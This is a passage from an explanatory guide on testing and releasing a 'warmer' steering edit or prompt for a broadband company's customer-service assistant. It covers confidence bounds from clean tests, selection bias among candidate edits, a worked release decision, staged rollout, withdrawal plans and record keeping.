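*Activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have similar weaknesses. An engineer could ask one whether the assistant is about to offer a refund. *Activation Oracles* (2025) lists reliability and poor calibration as important limitations. Poor calibration means that an oracle's confidence is a bad guide to whether it is right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites evidence that a language model's stated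 confidence is almost useless for predicting whether its answer is correct, and reports the same problem in steered oracles. Training an oracle for the assistant might not help. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that an oracle trained on a particular model's activations can develop blind spots for particular concepts instead of getting better at reading that model.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and that Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools of this kind. But the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

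The autoencoder's descriptions are more useful for deciding what to investigate. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's first language being Russian, which led Anthropic to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The company could use descriptions of the edited assistant in the same way. If several mention a customer being owed something, the engineer should write more refund tests, but the existing tests are still necessary even if none do.

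### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose that the assistant makes a forbidden promise with probability *p* in each conversation. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The formula gives the earlier figure of about 1% for the 300 conversations in the company's policy test. An assistant that fails once in every 200 conversations would pass the test 22% of the time.

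| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The 50 reports of an overheating router are the weakest part of the specification. Even if the assistant gives the safety instructions in all 50 tests, it could still omit them for one customer in 17. Since someone could be injured without them, the company should run far more of these tests or have ordinary software insert the instructions whenever a customer mentions heat or smoke. The software is probably better because it doesn't depend on the edit.

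The bound also assumes that the conversations are independent. If the engineer wrote 30 conversations and had a language model reword each one ten times, the results may provide little more evidence than 30 trials would, and the bound could be closer to 10% than 1%. Missed failures also raise the bound, to 3 / (0.8 × 300), or 1.25%, if the checker spots only 80% of forbidden promises.

A single failure doesn't have to rule out releasing the edit, but it raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of conversations tested. For 300 conversations, that is 1.6%. If another 300 produce no failures, the honest result is one failure in 600, and reporting only the clean batch would be cheating.

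### Luck in the winning candidate

These calculations apply to an edit that the company chose before the test. If it uses the test results to choose among many edits, luck inflates the chosen edit's results, as it does in a sweep of strengths.

Suppose the engineer tries eight features at five strengths each, which gives 40 candidates, and people would prefer every one of them to the unedited reply exactly 67% of the time. None of them meets the 70% minimum. With 200 pairs of replies, each measured rate has a standard error of

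√(0.67 × 0.33 / 200) = 0.033

or 3.3 percentage points. The best of 40 independent results will on average be about 2.2 standard errors too high, so the winner will appear to score about 74%. Using the same messages for every candidate makes their errors more alike and the inflation somewhat smaller, but it doesn't remove it.

Rare failures are easier still to miss. A candidate that makes forbidden promises in 1% of conversations has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 without one. If 20 such candidates take the test on separate sets of conversations, the chance that at least one has a clean record is

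1 − (1 − 0.049)²⁰ = 0.63

A company that discards every candidate with a failure and releases the survivor would probably believe that it had found a safe edit.

The remedy is to divide the customer messages into three parts before starting. The engineer can use the first freely to build edits and the second to choose between them. The third stays unopened until the choice is final. Hiramatsu and colleagues similarly used separate instructions for describing their directions, scoring the descriptions and measuring consistency.

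They also tested whether the filter itself had produced the good results, since they had kept only the directions that passed it. They applied it to randomly chosen differences between activations and found that filtering explained part of the improvement, although their method still did better in most settings. The company could run the same control by putting a few random directions through its whole selection process. If one of them reaches the final round, the process is too easy to pass.

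The company can put several finalists through the last test if it adjusts the bound for the number tested. If it tests *k* finalists on *n* conversations each and keeps one with no failures, the upper bound on that finalist's failure rate rises from 3/*n* to about ln(20*k*)/*n*. With two finalists and 300 conversations each, the bound is about 3.7/300, or 1.2%.

### The decision on the warmer assistant

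The broadband company now has three candidate edits and a prompt that contains the same request. The figures below are invented results for the messages set aside for choosing between candidates, and the accuracy figures include the margin of error.

| | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the unedited reply (minimum 70%) | 76% | 75% | 74% | 72% |
| Called excessive (maximum 5%) | 4% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
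| Largest plausible fall in accuracy (maximum 3 points) | 2.1 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Descriptions matched to "warmer" | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Edit A turns up the feature labelled "the assistant acknowledges the user's frustration". It has the highest preference score and meets every numerical limit, but seven of the ten readers' descriptions match "more apologetic". The engineer rereads the replies and finds that most begin with "I'm sorry", even when the customer only wants to know the opening hours. These replies passed the rubric because a stock phrase earns one of the two points for acknowledgement, and only a reply with no points fails. The company rejects the edit because its label is wrong. It also changes the rubric so that an apology to someone who hasn't complained counts as a failure.

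Edit B combines a feature for friendly conversation with less bureaucratic language. Readers describe it correctly, but 40 of 1,000 answers change from right to wrong and 20 change from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 2 percentage points, or up to 3.5 with the margin of error, so the company rejects the edit. The engineer could try a lower strength, but that would be a new candidate and would have to go through the selection again.

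Edit C uses a narrower feature from a larger dictionary, one for replies that refer back to what the customer has said. Edit C and the prompt both go on to the final test. On the unopened messages, people prefer edit C's reply to the unedited one in 142 of 200 pairs, and the prompted reply to the unedited one in 144. The largest plausible drop in accuracy is 2.6 points with the edit and 2.2 with the prompt. With customers who state a false belief, it is 2.8 and 2.4 points. Neither version makes a forbidden promise in 300 conversations, and both give the safety instructions in all 50 router reports.

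The engineer then has people compare the two versions directly. They prefer edit C in 104 of 200 pairs, or 52%, with a margin of error of 7 points. The company can't distinguish this result from a tie, though people may slightly prefer one version or the other.

The company releases the prompt instead of the edit. The two scored equally, but anyone can read the prompt and change it in a minute, while the edit requires access to the model's activations and an engineer who understands it. Yang and colleagues' comparisons also suggest that an edit with the same effect as a good prompt is likely to have more side effects, including some the company hasn't tested for.

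The company might have released the edit instead if it had needed a different level of warmth for each kind of conversation, since an edit's strength is easier to adjust. Leaving the assistant as it was would also have been reasonable. With the prompt, the assistant gives about ten fewer correct answers in every 1,000, and the manager accepted a loss of that size when writing the specification.

### Release and withdrawal

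A test can't include everything customers will write, so the company first tries the prompt on 5% of household customers. It assigns customers at random and keeps each one on the same version, because an assistant whose tone changed from day to day would confuse people and spoil the comparison.

With 10,000 conversations a month, the first month of the release covers about 500. If none contains a forbidden promise, the upper bound on the rate of such promises in ordinary conversations is 0.6%. But if only one customer in 20 presses for a refund, only about 25 of those conversations test that situation, and the upper bound for them is still about 11%. A small release is useful for revealing kinds of message nobody anticipated, but the prepared tests give better evidence about rare situations the company already knows about.

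The company should write down in advance what would make it withdraw the new version. For example, it could withdraw it the same day if a reply omits a safety instruction or promises an unauthorised refund, and investigate afterwards whether the old version would have done the same. For problems that take longer to appear, such as more customers calling back about the same bill, it should compare the two groups on a date fixed beforehand. Checking every morning and stopping at the first bad day would bring back the selection problem, because some days will look bad by chance.

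The engineer should test withdrawing the change before the release, because withdrawal has to work quickly. If the change is a new prompt, the engineer can simply restore the old one. If it is an edit to the model, the engineer can set the edit's strength to zero, turn off random sampling and confirm that the assistant's replies exactly match the unedited model's. The company should also record which version produced each stored reply, so that after a withdrawal it can find the customers who received promises from the new version.

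### Records and retesting

Most of the record should already exist if each step was done properly. People are most likely to leave out the failures and the number of attempts.

| What to keep | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The original request, the specification and later changes to either | Seeing whether the target moved after the results came in |
| Model version, dictionary, layer, feature numbers, signs, strengths and unit of strength | Rebuilding the edit exactly |
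| Every candidate tried, including the rejected ones | Judging how much luck went into the winner |
| Which messages served for building, choosing and the final test | Keeping used messages out of the next final test |
| Readers' descriptions and every answer that changed from right to wrong | Checking the judgement behind the scores |
| The decision, who made it, and the conditions for withdrawal | Knowing who can turn the new version off, and when |

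Records of rejected edits can also help with the next request. Ong and colleagues predicted a new edit's side effects best by copying the measured effects of the most similar earlier edit. These predictions had a rank correlation of 0.47 to 0.52 with the real effects, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 for their own forecasts. They had about 50 measured edits per model to copy from, so a company with three shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

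When the model changes, the company would have to rebuild edit C from the request. It can keep the prompt, but it should repeat the final test with fresh messages. A smaller change can also require a partial retest. If the company starts serving customers in Spanish, it needs to test Spanish replies, and if it changes its refund policy, it needs to rewrite the 300 refund conversations before running them again.
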